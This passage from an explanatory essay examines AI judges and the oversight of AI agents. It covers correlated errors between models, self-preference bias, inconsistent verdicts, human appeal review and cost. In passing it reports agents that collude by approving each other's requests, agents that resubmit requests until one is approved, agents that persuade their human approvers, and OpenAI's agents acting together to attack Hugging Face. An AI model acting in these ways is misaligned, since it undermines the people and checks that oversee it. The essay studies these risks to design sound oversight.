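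The paper's authors include employees of the State Information Center and the national internet registry, which helps to operate the system. The paper appeared before the system's public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and contains no results from its use. They do not argue that other countries should copy the system, and they say that nobody should use such a scheme where courts cannot restrain the authorities that hold the information.

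### Can one model judge another?

The Oracle and Jing's gate follow fixed rules, so they do not form a theory of a case and then defend it, as people do. They also cannot determine whether the factory owner's second press really broke down. A language model can consider such an explanation, which makes it attractive as a judge, but the owner then has to ask how independent the model is of the agent it judges.

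In a 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models are by how often they make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. They then had models judge one another's answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers took account of how accurate those models were. Earlier research had found that models favour their own output, and an owner does not remove that bias by appointing a different but similar model as judge.

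In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues studied shared errors on a larger scale, across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers differed.

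Goel's group also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A second check adds much less protection when it repeats the first one's mistakes, so buying the judge from another company may help less with the best models than with weaker ones. Both studies used the models available in 2025, so their exact figures may not apply to the models of late 2026. They also used mostly exam-style questions, and judging an agent accused of splitting an order is a different sort of problem.

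An AI judge can also give different answers to the same case. Jing gave three newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the same cases five times with the randomness setting at zero. Depending on the model, the answers agreed in 49% to 71% of cases. An agent that can keep resubmitting a request might eventually get it approved, so a refusal should stand until a person or a different kind of check reviews it.

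Agents may also approve one another's requests. Two agents that do this have the same freedom as one that approves its own, so a company does not necessarily separate the roles by barring agents from approving their own actions. Jing cites this warning from an industry analysis and did not test collusion between agents. A company also cannot assume that separate agents will stay separate, since OpenAI's did not before they attacked Hugging Face. An approving agent should at least have no way to receive favours from the agent it checks, and an owner should be able to see who approved what.

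### How far the comparison with officials goes

Separating human officials works partly because they have different interests. A judge with secure tenure can acquit without losing her job. An AI judge has no career to protect, and its independence depends on who can change its instructions, replace it or switch it off. If the factory owner's supplier controls both the purchasing agent and its judge, a single update could weaken both at once. A judge controlled by an insurer or an auditor would probably be more independent than a second model controlled by the supplier, even if the two models shared some errors.

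Penalties also work differently. The agents in the market experiment were told to maximise profit, so a fine worked against their goal. An agent that is trying to finish a task regardless of expense may ignore a fine. AgentCity makes the owner pay instead, but that works only if the owner can correct the agent. If an agent does not respond to money, taking away its access is likely to be more effective.

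The usual objection to separating roles, that it costs too much, is weaker for AI agents because a company can add another automated check for far less than a second official's salary. In Jing's tests, the fixed-rule gate used no language model, so it had no model fees, while the three commercial models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

People are still expensive to employ, which limits how many final appeals they can hear. The market experiment produced 742 warnings, fines and suspensions in 90 runs, or about eight per run, in a market with only two companies. A panel of five people could not hear every such case in an economy of thousands of agents. Most decisions would have to stand unless someone appealed, much as most charges against American employers end before the National Labor Relations Board hears them. Jing also warns that an agent can persuade the person it asks for approval.

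An owner who reviews only appeals will miss the actions that the judge wrongly approved, because an agent has no reason to appeal an approval. He should also review a random sample of approved actions, looking at the bank records and the supplier's invoices as well as his agents' summaries.
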